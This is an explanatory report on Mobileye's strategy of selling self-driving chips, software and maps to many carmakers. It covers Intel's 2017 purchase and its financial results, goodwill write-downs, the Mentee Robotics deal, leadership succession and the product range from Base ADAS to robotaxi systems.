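# Mobileye and Intel's strategy of supplying self-driving systems to many carmakers

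## How self-driving systems are built, bought and sold

A self-driving system is a set of sensors, computer hardware and software that does some or all of the driving in a vehicle. Two kinds of company develop these systems. A platform supplier sells its system to several carmakers (known in the industry as OEMs) or to fleet operators. A vertically integrated developer also controls the car, the ride service or both.

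Mobileye, an Israeli company founded in 1999, is a platform supplier. By the end of 2025 carmakers had put its chips into more than 230 million vehicles, according to Mobileye's *Form 10-K* for that year, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Intel, the American chip maker, bought the company in 2017 to sell self-driving chips, software and maps to any carmaker. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and the electric carmaker Tesla instead developed systems for their own services and cars. In June 2026 Mobileye moved partly towards their approach when it decided to run robotaxis (vehicles that carry paying passengers and are meant to drive without a human) as well as supply other companies.

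### The parts of the system

A self-driving car's sensors send data to a computer in the vehicle. Cameras record color and detail, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser pulses. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a research car, a Toyota Prius, with two lidars on the roof and an onboard PC that has a 16-core processor, 256 gigabytes of memory and two Nvidia graphics cards. That hardware is fine for a prototype, but a car for ordinary buyers needs a computer that is much cheaper and draws much less power. Mobileye serves this market with EyeQ, a family of chips it sells with its perception software.

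Perception software turns the raw data into a description of the scene. *Txt2Sce* (2025) uses Autoware, an open-source driving system, as its typical example. Autoware's perception module identifies the moving objects around the vehicle and tracks them to predict where they will go. A localization module then combines map data with sensor readings to estimate the vehicle's position and speed.

The map also includes details that sensors may detect too late or not at all, such as the shape of the road past a bend or which traffic light applies to which lane. Mobileye builds its maps from small data reports that customers' cars send as they drive, a method it calls Road Experience Management (REM).

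*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) separates choosing a route to the destination from making local decisions along the way, which it divides into three parts. Behavior planning decides what to do (overtake the parked van, or wait), path planning sets the line to follow, and trajectory planning sets the speed at each point on that line. Control software then converts the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands. In the research Prius, this step required a custom interface, the "Movebox", to translate Autoware's commands into messages that the car's electronics accept. Anyone who develops driving software without making the car has to solve the same problem, usually with the carmaker's help.

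A driverless vehicle also needs remote support and a ride service. When the self-driving system meets a situation it cannot handle, it brings the vehicle to a safe stop or contacts a remote operator, who can help with a new route or a question about traffic rules. The ride service consists of the booking app, routing for the whole fleet, charging, cleaning and repair.

The parts are harder to separate than the list suggests. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes them as a tightly coupled pipeline, in which planning depends on accurate localization and control depends on planning. An error early in the pipeline spreads to everything after it. Some developers also train a single neural network to do several of these jobs at once, which leaves fewer points where the work could be divided between companies.

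### Levels of automation

How much of this a carmaker needs depends on how much of the driving the system will do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the scale the industry uses, which runs from 0 to 5. SAE is an association of engineers, and the industry usually calls the standard J3016. The examples below come from a one-page chart, SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022).

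| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human | Automatic emergency braking, blind spot warning |
| 1 | The human | Lane centering or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The human, who must supervise constantly | Lane centering and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | The system, but the human must take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | The system, within set conditions | Local driverless taxi |
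| 5 | The system, everywhere and in all conditions | As Level 4, without the limits |

Driver assistance (ADAS) covers Levels 0 to 2. SAE International says the person behind the wheel is still the driver at these levels, "even if your feet are off the pedals", so a car that steers itself down a highway with the driver's hands in their lap may well be at Level 2. SAE pointed out in an earlier summary, *Automated Driving*, that the levels are technical rather than legal, and that one car can operate at different levels depending on which feature is on.

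Mahmood Hikmet, head of research and development at the shuttle company Ohmio, says in Popular Science's *The 6 terms you need to know to understand self-driving cars* that a level on the scale specifies only which duties fall to the human and which to the system. He objects to reading the levels as a ranking of quality, as people often do. A Level 2 system that handles city streets under supervision may be harder to engineer than a Level 3 system that works only in highway traffic jams.

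For the companies, the large step is from Level 2 to Level 3, because from Level 3 up the human is no longer the driver and somebody else may be held responsible for a crash. Robotaxi developers aim for Level 4. Many run their vehicles for a long time with a safety driver on board, and the important milestone is driver-out operation, which means driving on public roads with no safety driver in the vehicle.

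### From chip maker to fleet operator

Carmakers usually buy driver-assistance systems through a supplier rather than directly from the developer. Mobileye designs its EyeQ chip with STMicroelectronics, a European chip company that manufactures it or has a partner factory do so. Mobileye then sells most of its chips to Tier 1 suppliers, the firms that deal directly with carmakers, such as Aptiv, Magna, Valeo and ZF. The Tier 1 supplier builds the chip into a unit for a particular car, and the carmaker installs the unit. Robotaxis involve one more sale, from the vehicle maker to a fleet operator or ride-hailing company.

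Mobileye is exposed to other companies' decisions. In the fourth quarter of 2025, EyeQ volumes fell 11 percent from a year earlier, which Mobileye attributed mainly to unusually tight inventories at its Tier 1 customers. Mobileye also warns that these customers may develop rival products. It names the Tier 1 firms Bosch, Continental and Denso as competitors, and counts carmakers with in-house systems, such as Tesla and Mercedes-Benz, as indirect competitors.

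### Four meanings of "open"

Mobileye and its customers have called its technology open, and the word can mean at least four things here.

It can mean any carmaker may buy the system. Mobileye fits this meaning, since it had more than 50 carmakers as active customers at the end of 2025.

"Open" can mean that the customer may program the system. In July 2022 Mobileye released its first software development kit. According to Intel's *Mobileye Launches EyeQ Kit*, it lets carmakers run their own code on the EyeQ chip alongside Mobileye's. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, refers to "your open platform" in a quotation on Mobileye's *EyeQ Kit* product page. Mobileye describes its later programming tools more modestly, as a "middle ground between open and closed systems".

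A stricter sense is that the parts connect through published interfaces or standards, so a buyer can replace one company's part with another's. Personal computers work this way, but cars mostly do not, apart from a few parts such as tires and spark plugs. Mobileye published its rules for safe driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017, and it leads the working group behind a related industry standard, IEEE 2846. But a shared definition of safe driving does not let a carmaker replace Mobileye's perception software with a competitor's.

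Finally, some systems, such as Autoware, are open source, so anyone may read, change and reuse the code. Mobileye's technology is proprietary. The company held 439 US patents at the end of 2025 and relies on trade secrets to protect much of the rest of its technology.

Mobileye's claim to be open rests mainly on selling to any carmaker and letting carmakers write part of the software. A system sold this way can still be very hard to replace once a carmaker has designed a car around it.

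### The case for buying

The main argument for supplying many carmakers is that it spreads the cost of development, which stays much the same however many cars use the system. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a self-driving system competitive takes $1 billion of engineering a year. A carmaker that develops its own system and installs it in 500,000 cars a year has to recover $2,000 per car, while a supplier whose customers together install its system in 5 million cars a year has to recover $200. Consistent with this emphasis on development, about 85 percent of Mobileye's roughly 4,200 employees worked in research and development at the end of 2025.

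The second argument is pooled data. Mobileye estimates that more than 8 million cars contributed to its maps in 2025, and it collected 34.5 billion miles of road data that year. Few carmakers could match this with their own customers alone. But each carmaker's cars also improve the maps that its competitors use. Another argument is speed. A carmaker that starts with working perception software can skip years of data collection and testing, and can put its engineers on the parts that buyers notice.

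The $1,800 difference in the example is a significant amount for a car, but it covers only engineering. Every car also needs its own sensors and chips. Mobileye estimates that the self-driving equipment on a typical robotaxi costs tens of thousands of dollars, and thinks this has to fall to several thousand for consumer cars. The supplier also wants a profit. Each carmaker must still fit the system to its own models and test it there, and the more customization it asks for, the less of the work it shares with other carmakers.

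The sum also assumes that the 5 million cars exist. A design win, a carmaker's choice of a supplier for a future model, does not guarantee sales. The sales also have to be of the right product. Mobileye shipped about 35.7 million systems in 2025, but the great majority were chips for basic driver assistance, and its average price per system in the fourth quarter was $50.80. It delivered just over 350,000 units of SuperVision, its hands-free system for driving under supervision, between the launch in 2021 and the end of 2025. The lone carmaker in the example installs more systems than that in a single year. Mobileye could fairly reply that its cheap and expensive products share much of their technology, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of the advanced work the cheap chips pay for.

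A robotaxi operator earns fares from the same vehicle for years, so it can afford a cost per vehicle that no car buyer would accept. Dividing costs by the number of cars sold is therefore the wrong way to judge robotaxis.

### The case for building

A cost comparison cannot measure the value of control. A carmaker with its own system can change it when it likes, offer something its competitors cannot buy, and ignore a supplier's schedule and price list.

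The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* defines an interface between two parts as modular if there are no unpredictable interdependencies across it, which lets separate companies develop the two parts. When the design of one part depends on the other's in ways nobody can predict, a single team has to develop both. A driver-assistance camera that triggers the brakes is close to the modular case. A system that plans and carries out whole journeys, with each stage depending on the one before, looks much more like the interdependent case, at least until the technology stabilizes.

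The car industry has already tried modularity on a large scale, as Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) describe in *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs*, based on interviews at nine carmakers and many of their suppliers. In the late 1990s Ford, Fiat, Chrysler and others set out to copy the personal computer industry. Suppliers would design and build whole modules, such as seats or instrument panels, and the carmakers would concentrate on their "core competence". This was an odd model to choose, because computer makers had lost both power and profit to the suppliers of their key modules, including Intel.

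The plan went wrong within a few years. Ford's purchasing staff worried about depending on a supplier with poor quality, and Fiat's engineers worried that a good supplier would keep its best ideas for other customers. Some carmakers paid for engineering twice, because their own engineers did "shadow engineering" to check the suppliers' designs. Fiat dropped the strategy by 2001, and Ford closed its modularity task force in 2003. They kept outsourcing, but to their own closed specifications. The share of seats that carmakers bought as complete modules fell from 70 percent in 2005 to 30 percent in 2015, with the rest assembled from components.

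Jacobides and colleagues explain the carmakers' recovery by features of the car industry that the computer industry lacked. Carmakers bear most of the legal liability for defects and have to certify the vehicle, so they need to understand how all its parts fit together. They own the brand and control the route to the buyer through their dealers. Models also change only every four to six years, which gave carmakers time to reconsider. How much these features matter to a carmaker probably depends on what it sells. *Innovation, Modularity, and Vertical Deintegration* found that in the early US car industry, makers of more expensive cars kept more of the work in-house than makers of cheaper ones, which is consistent with wanting to stand out through unique components.

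MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae (2024), in *Revisiting Disruption*, find that carmakers have kept their position through the shift to electric cars, but consider them much less well placed in connected, autonomous and shared services, where their existing skills count for less. Their interviews were overwhelmingly with people in the United States and Europe, so they thinly cover China, where much of the new competition comes from. Ford could reverse course on modules because its modularity program had moved slowly and had no united group inside the company to defend it. Chrysler and Fiat had adopted modules because they no longer had the expertise themselves; a Ford interviewee said of Chrysler that "they lost all of their people". Even so, by 2005 Fiat was moving the design of its core products back to its own engineers. If MacDuffie and colleagues are right about carmakers' existing skills,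 carmakers may find it harder to take back driving software than seats, because they have less expertise of their own to return to.

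## Intel's purchase of Mobileye and its results

By 2017 carmakers relied on Mobileye for driving software that few of them could write themselves. The software recognized cars, pedestrians, lanes and signs in images from a small camera behind the windshield, so that the car could warn the driver or brake. Amnon Shashua, a computer science professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had founded the company with the businessman Ziv Aviram, and they listed it on the New York Stock Exchange in 2014. In the Fortune article *Why Intel Bought Mobileye*, Korosec (2017) described it as the largest supplier of chips for these vision systems, with nearly two dozen carmakers as users, including Audi, BMW, Ford and General Motors. Mobileye was small but very profitable, with revenue of about $358 million in 2016 and a net profit margin of roughly 30 percent.

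### The terms of the deal

On March 13, 2017, Intel (2017) announced that it would buy all of Mobileye's shares for $63.54 each in cash, or about $15.3 billion in total. The share price was roughly 34 percent above the last close, and the total was about 43 times Mobileye's revenue for the previous year. Intel offered this much for a maker of camera chips because it expected the company to become something much larger. It estimated that vehicle systems, data and services for self-driving would be a market of up to $70 billion a year by 2030.

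Some investors thought the price was absurd. Citron Research, a firm that bets on falling share prices, had called Mobileye "the short of 2016". Mike Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Korosec that Intel could probably have developed the technology itself with more time, but was paying a huge price to start out among the leaders.

Intel completed its offer that August. Unusually for a buyer of its size, it moved its own Automated Driving Group into Mobileye instead of absorbing the company, and put Shashua in charge of both (Intel, 2017). Intel was therefore buying a management team and a strategy as well as chips. Shashua became Mobileye's chief executive and a senior vice president of Intel, Aviram retired, and the headquarters stayed in Israel.

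### Data from cars

Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, explained the purchase to his employees by writing, "We are a DATA company." He expected the average autonomous car to produce about 4,000 gigabytes of data a day by 2020, as much as 3,000 people would. Somebody would have to process, transmit and store the data, and Intel was the dominant maker of processors for data centers.

The cars did not arrive on that schedule, and at the end of 2025 Mobileye still earned substantially all of its revenue from driver assistance. The argument also had a more basic flaw, already visible in 2017. A car's cameras produce enormous amounts of data, but almost nobody needs to keep it. Mobileye's own REM maps need only small reports from each car. Korosec put these at under 10 kilobytes per kilometer and said they were small because no one wants to pay for massive uploads.

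By a rough calculation, the 34.5 billion miles of road data that Mobileye collected in 2025 came to at most 555 terabytes, if the reports are still that small. By Krzanich's estimate, 140 autonomous cars would produce about that much in a day, though his estimate was for data produced inside the car, not data sent out of it. Data centers can only earn money from data that reaches them, and Mobileye specialized in sending very little.

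Training neural networks for self-driving takes a great deal of data center computing, but the industry has mostly bought graphics processors for that work, especially from Nvidia.

### Processors, from the car to the data center

Intel also expected to sell processors for self-driving cars. It said highly automated cars would need its Xeon server processors, programmable chips, memory and fast connections, together with Mobileye's EyeQ4 and EyeQ5. In August it said Mobileye would supply the "eyes" and Intel the "brains". The two companies were already working with BMW on a joint self-driving platform along these lines.

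Intel's processors and factories do not appear to have ever become central to Mobileye's products. EyeQ took over much of the work Intel had planned for the "brains", and Mobileye (2026) describes its newest hands-free and eyes-off systems as based on its own EyeQ6 High chip. STMicroelectronics, not Intel, manufactures the chips.

The payments between the two companies are small. Mobileye's *Notice of 2026 Annual Stockholders’ Meeting* (2026) puts the cost of the company's technology agreement with Intel at $2.3 million for 2025, equal to about 0.2 percent of the $1,151 million Mobileye spent on research and development that year. Administrative services from Intel cost another $2.2 million, and office leases cost $2.6 million.

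The companies' agreements also allow Intel to buy EyeQ chips for internal use but not to resell them, either alone or in a bundle. Intel therefore cannot sell a combined package of Intel and Mobileye chips under the current terms, although the 2017 announcement seemed to promise one.

Radar is a partial exception, because Intel owns some of the radar technology that the two companies developed and licenses it to Mobileye without royalties for use in cars. Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs Intel's manufacturing, has been a Mobileye director since August 2025. His appointment may make it easier to discuss moving production to Intel, but it doesn't commit either company to doing so.

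### One supplier for the whole industry

Shashua made the part of the argument that mattered most to carmakers. In the August announcement, he said that self-driving needs both proprietary software and "versatile open-system hardware platforms" that customers can adapt, and that Intel and Mobileye together gave the car industry "a single partner" with experience of both.

Something close to this happened in driver assistance. In 2017 Mobileye counted more than 25 carmakers whose models used or would use its products, and by the end of 2025 it was working with more than 50. The definitions differ a little, so the number may not quite have doubled. Its shipments grew by 23 percent in 2025. Ramsey had predicted much of this at the time of the deal, because fewer than 10 percent of new cars sold in the United States in 2016 had driver-assistance systems, he expected that share to rise a lot,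 and Mobileye had most of the market.

Mobileye has not yet delivered self-driving, the harder half of the promise. In October 2026, nine years after the purchase, Shashua still called driver-out performance a "critical milestone" ahead of the company, according to *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026) in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Intel's forecast of a $70 billion market, which covered every company's sales, has four years left to run. Mobileye's 2025 revenue was less than 3 percent of that figure.

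The least ambitious reason for the purchase has therefore held up best. Stefan Heck, who ran a startup that made driver-monitoring cameras, told Korosec that "Intel loves high-margin chip businesses". Intel bought the leading such business in a market that was about to grow quickly, but the price it paid also reflected its more ambitious goals.

### From subsidiary to listed company

Mobileye returned to the stock market in October 2022, this time on Nasdaq, at a value of about $17 billion, only 11 percent more than Intel had paid five years earlier.

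The shares then rose quickly. In early 2026, when the company was worth $8 billion, Globes' *Mobileye hits all-time low* put its value 79 percent below the peak, which implies a peak of about $38 billion. In June 2023, with the shares still high, Intel sold 38.5 million of them, only about 5 percent of the company, at $42 each.

Intel made its next large sale of Mobileye shares in July 2025, at a much lower price. It sold 57.5 million shares to the public at $16.50 each, and Mobileye bought back another 6.2 million from Intel for $100 million. Intel received about $1.02 billion in total after the underwriters' discount. It also converted 50 million of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, into ordinary Class A shares and kept them.

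In January 2025, Intel owned about 88 percent of Mobileye, which then had 711.5 million Class B shares (Mobileye, 2025). By April 2026, Mobileye listed Intel as holding all 597.8 million remaining Class B shares and 50 million Class A shares, or about 77 percent of the company and 96.9 percent of the votes. The number of Class A shares fell slightly by the end of June, but this barely changed Intel's percentage.

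When Intel's stake in Mobileye fell below 80 percent, Intel lost its right to buy new shares to keep the stake at 80.1 percent, and the two companies stopped filing a joint US federal tax return. A fall below 50 percent would affect Mobileye's products more, because Mobileye would lose its licenses to patents held by some of Intel's subsidiaries.

Mobileye is thus a listed company whose outside shareholders have almost no say. Intel can elect the entire board by itself. Three of the nine directors nominated in 2026 were Intel executives, and the chair, Safroadu Yeboah-Amankwah, had been Intel's chief strategy officer until 2025. Mobileye classed four of the nine as independent, including Frank Yeary, who at the time also chaired Intel's board.

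Under this arrangement, a hostile buyer such as a rival carmaker cannot take over Mobileye unless Intel agrees to sell. That is an advantage for a supplier that needs carmakers to commit for many years.

### Revenue, losses and cash

Mobileye's accounts since 2023 look alarming at first sight.

| Period | Revenue ($ million) | Net loss ($ million) | Goodwill write-down ($ million) | Adjusted net profit ($ million) |
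|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 2,100 | 27 | 0 | 659 |
| 2024 | 1,654 | 3,090 | 2,695 | 205 |
| 2025 | 1,894 | 392 | 0 | 286 |
| January to September 2026 | about 1,560 | about 3,900 | 3,788 | 346 |

The adjusted figure, Mobileye's own measure, leaves out the write-downs, the yearly cost of technology and customer relationships acquired in takeovers (mostly Intel's of 2017), and the value of shares given to employees. The first two take no cash out of the business now. Leaving out the shares is harder to defend, since they are part of what engineers cost and they reduce other shareholders' stake in the company. Mobileye expected share-based pay of $376 million in 2026, a large expense for a company with revenue of about $2 billion. In April it announced a share buyback of up to $250 million, partly to offset this dilution.

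Cash flow is probably the more useful guide to Mobileye's results. In 2025 the company generated $602 million in cash from its operations, 51 percent more than in 2024, and spent only $79 million on property and equipment. It does this while spending about 61 percent of its revenue on research and development.

Mobileye's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $492 million, about 2 percent less than a year earlier but more than analysts had expected. Over the first nine months, revenue rose 7.6 percent and shipments of EyeQ chips rose 11 percent. Mobileye estimates that carmakers worldwide built 1 percent fewer cars in that period, so driver assistance is still spreading. In October, Globes reported that Mobileye had raised its full-year revenue forecast to between $1.995 billion and $2.02 billion, a range slightly below its 2023 revenue even at the top.

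### The goodwill write-downs

The two very large losses come from an accounting item called goodwill. When one company buys another, it records the assets it can identify, such as cash, buildings and patents, at their estimated value. If it paid more than these are worth after subtracting debts, it records the difference as goodwill. For example, a buyer that pays $15 billion for a company with $4 billion of identifiable net assets records $11 billion of goodwill. The buyer must test this figure regularly and write it down if the business no longer seems worth the amount recorded.

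Most of Mobileye's goodwill dates from Intel's purchase. The goodwill moved onto Mobileye's own balance sheet with the 2022 listing. Mobileye wrote off $2,695 million of goodwill in 2024, which left $8,200 million, and another $3,788 million in the first quarter of 2026. Together the write-downs removed nearly 60 percent of the goodwill Mobileye held at the start of 2024.

The write-down took no cash out of Mobileye and did not cause it to lose any customers or factories. Mobileye tested its goodwill in early 2026 because its market value had fallen and the economic and political outlook had become less certain, so the write-down mostly reflects what investors already thought. Citing both the falling share price and the write-down as evidence against Mobileye is largely counting the same thing twice. The write-downs are still about as official a judgment on the price Intel paid in 2017 as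 accounts can provide.

### The purchase of Mentee Robotics

Mobileye added new goodwill in the same quarter when it bought Mentee Robotics, an Israeli developer of humanoid robots, on February 3, 2026, for $900 million in cash and shares. The price was nearly half of Mobileye's 2025 revenue and about one and a half times its operating cash flow that year. Mobileye justifies the deal by arguing that robots and self-driving cars need similar AI, and that it knows how to turn such technology into a product at scale. It expected no revenue from Mentee in 2026, and Globes' *Mobileye seeks CEO with marketing expertise* (2026) reported that the robots will not go on sale before 2028.

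The deal was awkward because two of Mobileye's own leaders were among the sellers. Shashua was Mentee's chairman, co-founder and a large shareholder, and received 37.83 percent of the price, or about $341 million, half in cash and half in Mobileye shares. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer and another Mentee co-founder, received about $118 million. Together, they received just over half of the price. Shashua's son and son-in-law, who both worked at Mentee, received much smaller amounts.

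Mobileye's board approved the purchase on the advice of its strategy committee, and the audit committee approved it separately under the company's rules for deals with insiders, which require directors with an interest in a deal to stay out of the vote. Even so, Shashua stood to gain if Mobileye overpaid. He owned about 2 percent of Mobileye after the deal, so for each dollar of overpayment he would gain about 38 cents as a seller and lose about 2 cents as a shareholder. This does not mean Mobileye overpaid, and half of his payment rises or falls with its share price. But outside shareholders had to rely on the committees' judgment, and Intel elects Mobileye's board.

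The more practical worry for carmakers is that work on robots may now take some of Mobileye's best engineers away from driving systems. Carmakers choose a supplier for models that will be on sale for years, so they depend on its continued attention.

### The search for a new chief executive

That worry grew on July 23, 2026, when Shashua told the board that he would step down as chief executive as soon as it appointed a successor. According to Globes' *Amnon Shashua to step down as Mobileye CEO* (2026), he would remain a director, and the company had offered to make him chairman, but he had not decided whether to accept. A few days later he told employees that he wanted to focus on robotics rather than cars.

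Mobileye called this a planned transition and said it would use an outside firm to find candidates. Shashua told analysts that the next leader should have an "operational profile". That fits the company's problem quite well, because much of the technology exists and the difficult part now is persuading carmakers to install it and launching Mobileye's own planned robotaxi service. He also said that the successor might not be Israeli and that he would like more research centers abroad, including in the United States. At the end of 2025, more than nine in ten employees worked in Israel.

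Mobileye had still not named a successor to Shashua when it published its third-quarter results on October 29, and no appointment had become public by early December. Shashua will stay until the board finds a successor, so there is no deadline. Globes suggested that the uncertainty was probably why the shares fell that day despite good results. This explanation is plausible but speculative.

### Intel's investment

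Mobileye's shares had been falling long before Shashua's announcement. On October 23, 2026, they closed at a record low of $6.54, valuing the company at $5.6 billion, according to Globes' *Mobileye slumps to new low* (2026). By the end of the month, the company's value had recovered to about $6 billion, roughly 65 percent below its value at the 2022 listing and 61 percent below what Intel paid in 2017.

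At that value, Intel's remaining stake is worth about $4.6 billion. Intel also received about $1 billion from the July 2025 sale, and roughly $2.5 billion from the 2022 listing and the 2023 sale together. The total is a little over $8 billion, compared with a purchase price of $15.3 billion. This is a rough estimate because it leaves out any other cash Intel took from Mobileye or put into it while it owned the whole company. Counting what the $15.3 billion could have earned elsewhere in nine years would make the result look considerably worse.

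The best defense of Intel's investment is that Mobileye was worth more than twice the purchase price at its peak. If Intel had sold most of its shares then, people would remember the deal as a success. Selling that many at once would have pushed the price down, so Intel could not have captured the full gain. Still, it sold only a small part near the peak, and much of its loss comes from keeping the rest. Its 2025 sale, at $16.50 a share, was well below the $42 of two years earlier but two and a half times the price in October 2026.

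In hindsight the purchase was a bad investment. It also failed to achieve its strategic aims, since Mobileye did not become an important outlet for Intel's processors or factories.

### Mobileye's business

Mobileye's business has done much better than Intel's investment in it. Intel paid 43 times a year's revenue, while investors in October 2026 were paying about three times. Mobileye's revenue in 2025 was more than five times that of 2016, but the company's value still fell by more than half because buyers stopped paying in advance for future self-driving business.

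Mobileye's revenue has barely changed since 2023. The company had a 30 percent net profit margin when it was a small maker of camera chips. It now reports losses, partly because of accounting charges from the takeover and partly because it spends heavily on products that carmakers have yet to buy in large numbers. That spending could pay off if the products succeed, but if carmakers choose other suppliers or develop their own systems, Mobileye will have spent years of profits from its basic chips on products with too few buyers.

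At the end of 2025, Mobileye expected $24.5 billion of automotive revenue over the following eight years, 42 percent more than it had estimated three years earlier. Spread evenly, that is about $3.1 billion a year, roughly 50 percent more than its revenue in 2026. The company based the estimate on how many cars its customers said they planned to build when they chose Mobileye, and it warns that both volumes and prices may be lower.

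In October 2026, 12 analysts were positive on Mobileye's shares, 11 were neutral and two were negative. The bank Citi recommended buying the shares and expected spending on car safety to drive growth. RBC, another bank, set a target price of $5, below the shares' record low, because it saw competition getting stronger.

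## What Mobileye sells and how much a carmaker can change

Mobileye sells six systems for cars. The simplest is a camera that warns the driver of a likely collision, and the most advanced should one day drive a taxi with nobody at the wheel. At the end of 2025, Mobileye listed Base ADAS, Cloud-Enhanced ADAS and SuperVision as already on the road. Surround ADAS, Chauffeur and Drive were still to come.

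| Product | Sensors | Chips | What the driver must do | Price or profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base ADAS | One front camera | One EyeQ | Drive, with help | About $50 |
| Cloud-Enhanced ADAS | One front camera, plus map data | One EyeQ4 or later | Watch the road | For Stellantis, more than double the gross profit of an average basic unit |
| Surround ADAS | Up to six cameras and five radars | One EyeQ6 High | Watch the road; hands off on highways | Gross profit similar to the Stellantis system |
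| SuperVision | 11 cameras, radar optional | Two EyeQ5 High or EyeQ6 High | Watch the road; hands off on several kinds of road | Lower percentage margin than chips alone |
| Chauffeur | Cameras all round, imaging radars, one front lidar | Three EyeQ6 High | Stay in the seat and take over on request | Not yet on sale |
| Drive | Cameras, radars and lidars | Four EyeQ6 High | Nothing; remote staff can help | One-time fee plus a share of revenue per mile |

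### Systems the driver supervises

Base ADAS detects cars, pedestrians and cyclists ahead, warns drivers who drift out of their lane, and reads speed limits. The average price of $50.80 at the end of 2025 covered everything Mobileye shipped, including the much more expensive SuperVision, so a basic chip sells for a little less. Chinese carmakers pay even less. Moran Rojansky, the finance chief, told analysts on Mobileye's October 2025 earnings call that the average EyeQ price had fallen by about 50 cents in a year, mainly because of higher sales to Chinese carmakers.

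Gross profit is the price minus the direct cost of making the product. Mobileye reported an adjusted gross margin of 67 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025, which works out to roughly $34 of gross profit per system.

Cloud-Enhanced ADAS keeps the same camera and adds data from Mobileye's maps. The car can then stay centered in its lane on more types of road and help the driver at intersections. Stellantis, the group that owns Fiat, Jeep and Peugeot, will start using it in 2027. Mobileye (2026) expects to earn more than twice as much gross profit on each of these cars as on its average basic unit, which is probably close to $70 or more per car.

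An extra $35 or so is very little next to the price of a car, and Stellantis gets the improvement without adding hardware. On the July 2026 earnings call, Mobileye described the deal as a mostly software upgrade to an existing program, requiring little investment from the carmaker, according to Statementdog's Chinese-language record of the call, *Mobileye Global Inc (MBLY) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In October, Mobileye reported two more such orders, from a top-five global carmaker based in Asia and a large Japanese one, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026).

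Surround ADAS is a larger step, because it needs a new design and new testing. Its appeal is that many cars already have the sensors. Nimrod Nehushtan, who runs business development at Mobileye, said one customer's standard equipment included at least five cameras and five radars. Some of the cameras only showed the driver a picture while parking. Surround ADAS connects all the sensors to one EyeQ6 High chip, so the car can drive hands-free on highways at up to 130 kilometers per hour. The chip costs two to three times as much as the EyeQ6 Lite in basic systems. It also runs cool enough not to need liquid cooling, which many gasoline cars could not easily provide.

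Nehushtan gave Surround ADAS as an example of what a carmaker with its own software might still buy from Mobileye. General Motors had just announced its own eyes-off system for an expensive model. He argued that a carmaker can tolerate a delay in such a model, which may be 1 percent of its sales, but that a failure in its $30,000 cars would endanger its core business. This division makes sense, though it would leave Mobileye with the cheaper end of the market. By April 2026, when Mobileye (2026) announced an order from the Indian carmaker Mahindra, Surround ADAS had three customers.

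SuperVision covers more kinds of road. It can follow a whole route, change lanes, turn at intersections and park while the driver keeps watching. Mobileye sells it as a complete computer that contract manufacturers such as Quanta assemble, so a larger part of the price goes to other companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Mobileye's adjusted gross margin fell from 69 to 66 percent, partly because SuperVision made up more of the revenue. The memory in these computers has also become more expensive because AI data centers are buying up supply. Mobileye says it has passed the whole increase on to its customers, which protects its margin but raises the price of a slow-selling product. Shashua has promised carmakers a significantly cheaper SuperVision from about 2028.

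### Systems that drive by themselves

Chauffeur is the first product in the range that lets the driver look away from the road. Mobileye plans to begin with highways and add other roads later. The driver has to take over when the car reaches the limit of its permitted conditions. If the driver does not respond, the car stops safely at the roadside. As of October 2025, Mobileye planned to launch Chauffeur with Audi in 2027.

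The main additions are one lidar at the front and a set of imaging radars, which give a much more detailed picture than ordinary car radar. Mobileye develops these radars itself because it hopes they can replace several expensive lidars.

Drive removes the human driver and adds remote staff. Mobileye also charges for it differently, with the buyer paying once for the system and then a share of the revenue from each mile. On the October 2025 call, an analyst put the one-time payment at perhaps $40,000 to $45,000, and the executives neither confirmed nor corrected the number. Shashua expects Mobileye to lower the initial fee over time and take more per mile.

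If the analyst's figure is about right, one robotaxi brings Mobileye as much upfront revenue as 800 basic chips. Only $400 to $600 of that would be for the four EyeQ6 High processors, which each sell for two to three times the $50 price of a basic chip. The rest has to cover sensors and other hardware, years of software development and testing, and any profit.

### Parts in common

Surround ADAS, SuperVision, Chauffeur and Drive use one, two, three and four EyeQ6 High chips, respectively. They also share much of the perception software, the maps and the rules for safe driving. SuperVision and Chauffeur have the most in common. The circuit board in the new SuperVision is also the main board in Chauffeur, which adds a second board with the third chip to handle radar and lidar. A carmaker that has already tested SuperVision in its cars should therefore be able to add eyes-off driving without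 starting again.

That plan works best for carmakers that buy SuperVision first, and so far few have. An analyst suggested on the same call that carmakers now usually start with Surround ADAS, and Nehushtan agreed that the natural customers for it were existing buyers of basic systems. Surround ADAS runs SuperVision's software, but on a smaller computer with fewer cameras. A carmaker that moves from Surround ADAS to Chauffeur therefore has more new hardware to install and test than one that starts with SuperVision.

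Testing also explains how Mobileye intends to introduce its next chips. Shashua said it made no sense to replace the chip in an eyes-off system after the huge effort of proving that the system is safe. He wants EyeQ7 and EyeQ8 to work alongside EyeQ6, starting around 2029, in what he calls "mind-off" systems, in which a private driver could sleep and a robotaxi would not need remote staff. By the same reasoning, a carmaker would find it even harder to justify switching to another company's chip and software.

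### How REM makes a map

REM maps roads using ordinary customers' cars instead of special vehicles with lidar, which are expensive and produce maps that start to age as soon as the vehicles have passed. According to HERE Technologies, a mapping company that has worked with Mobileye, the camera records the road as usual, and the chip picks out the shape of the driving path and fixed landmarks beside it. The car compresses this into small packets and sends them to the cloud, where servers combine packets from many cars into a map called the Roadbook.

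CleanTechnica's *BMW & Mobileye To Integrate REM Data Generation Tech In BMW Models* (2017) gives a data rate of 10 kilobytes per kilometer. At that rate, a car driven 15,000 kilometers a year sends 150 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of high-definition video.

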